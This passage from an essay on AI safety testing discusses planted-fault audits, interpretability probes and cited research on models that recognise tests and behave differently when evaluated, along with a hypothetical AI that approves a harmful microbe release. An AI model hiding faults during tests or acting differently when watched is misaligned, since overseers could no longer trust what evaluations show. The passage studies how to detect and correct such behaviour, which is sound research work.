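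If auditors caught nearly all the planted faults, including ones designed to stay hidden during tests, Dewey's hope that problems will show up early would look more justified. If faults regularly got past every test, that would support MIRI's doubts about testing, though it wouldn't show that a theory of reasoning would do better. The results would apply only to faults somebody thought to plant. Natural ones may be subtler or work differently, and a superintelligence might have faults that no human auditor could understand.

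### Looking inside the network

Examining a network's internal activity could reveal things that its behaviour does not show. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical tool, trained on the internal activity of six open-weight models, could distinguish test prompts from real ones in every model. Its scores were above 0.7 on the scale Li and colleagues used, much better than guessing but far from reliable.

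Researchers can sometimes change a behaviour they find in a model. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. This is encouraging, although they knew what difference to look for because they had created it.

In the microbe case, engineers would want to find the system's internal prediction that the fisheries will collapse, strengthen it, and see whether the system then refuses to approve the release. Refusal would be evidence that predicted harm affects its decision, which would support the view that learned judgement is good enough. If the system still approved the release, it would have the kind of wrong goal that MIRI fears. Engineers could also strengthen the system's internal signal that a case is unfamiliar and see whether it then asks for help. Neither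 experiment would show whether the system's prediction about the fisheries was correct.

Interpretability tools also depend on induction. Researchers calibrate them on cases where they know what the network represents, but the same pattern might mean something else in a new situation or a stronger model. Researchers can estimate how often the tools fail on current networks by planting faults and checking whether the tools detect them.

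All four kinds of test assume that a system capable of making the pivotal decision works enough like the systems researchers studied. As with the firm's five tests, running more tests can't make up for doubt about that assumption.
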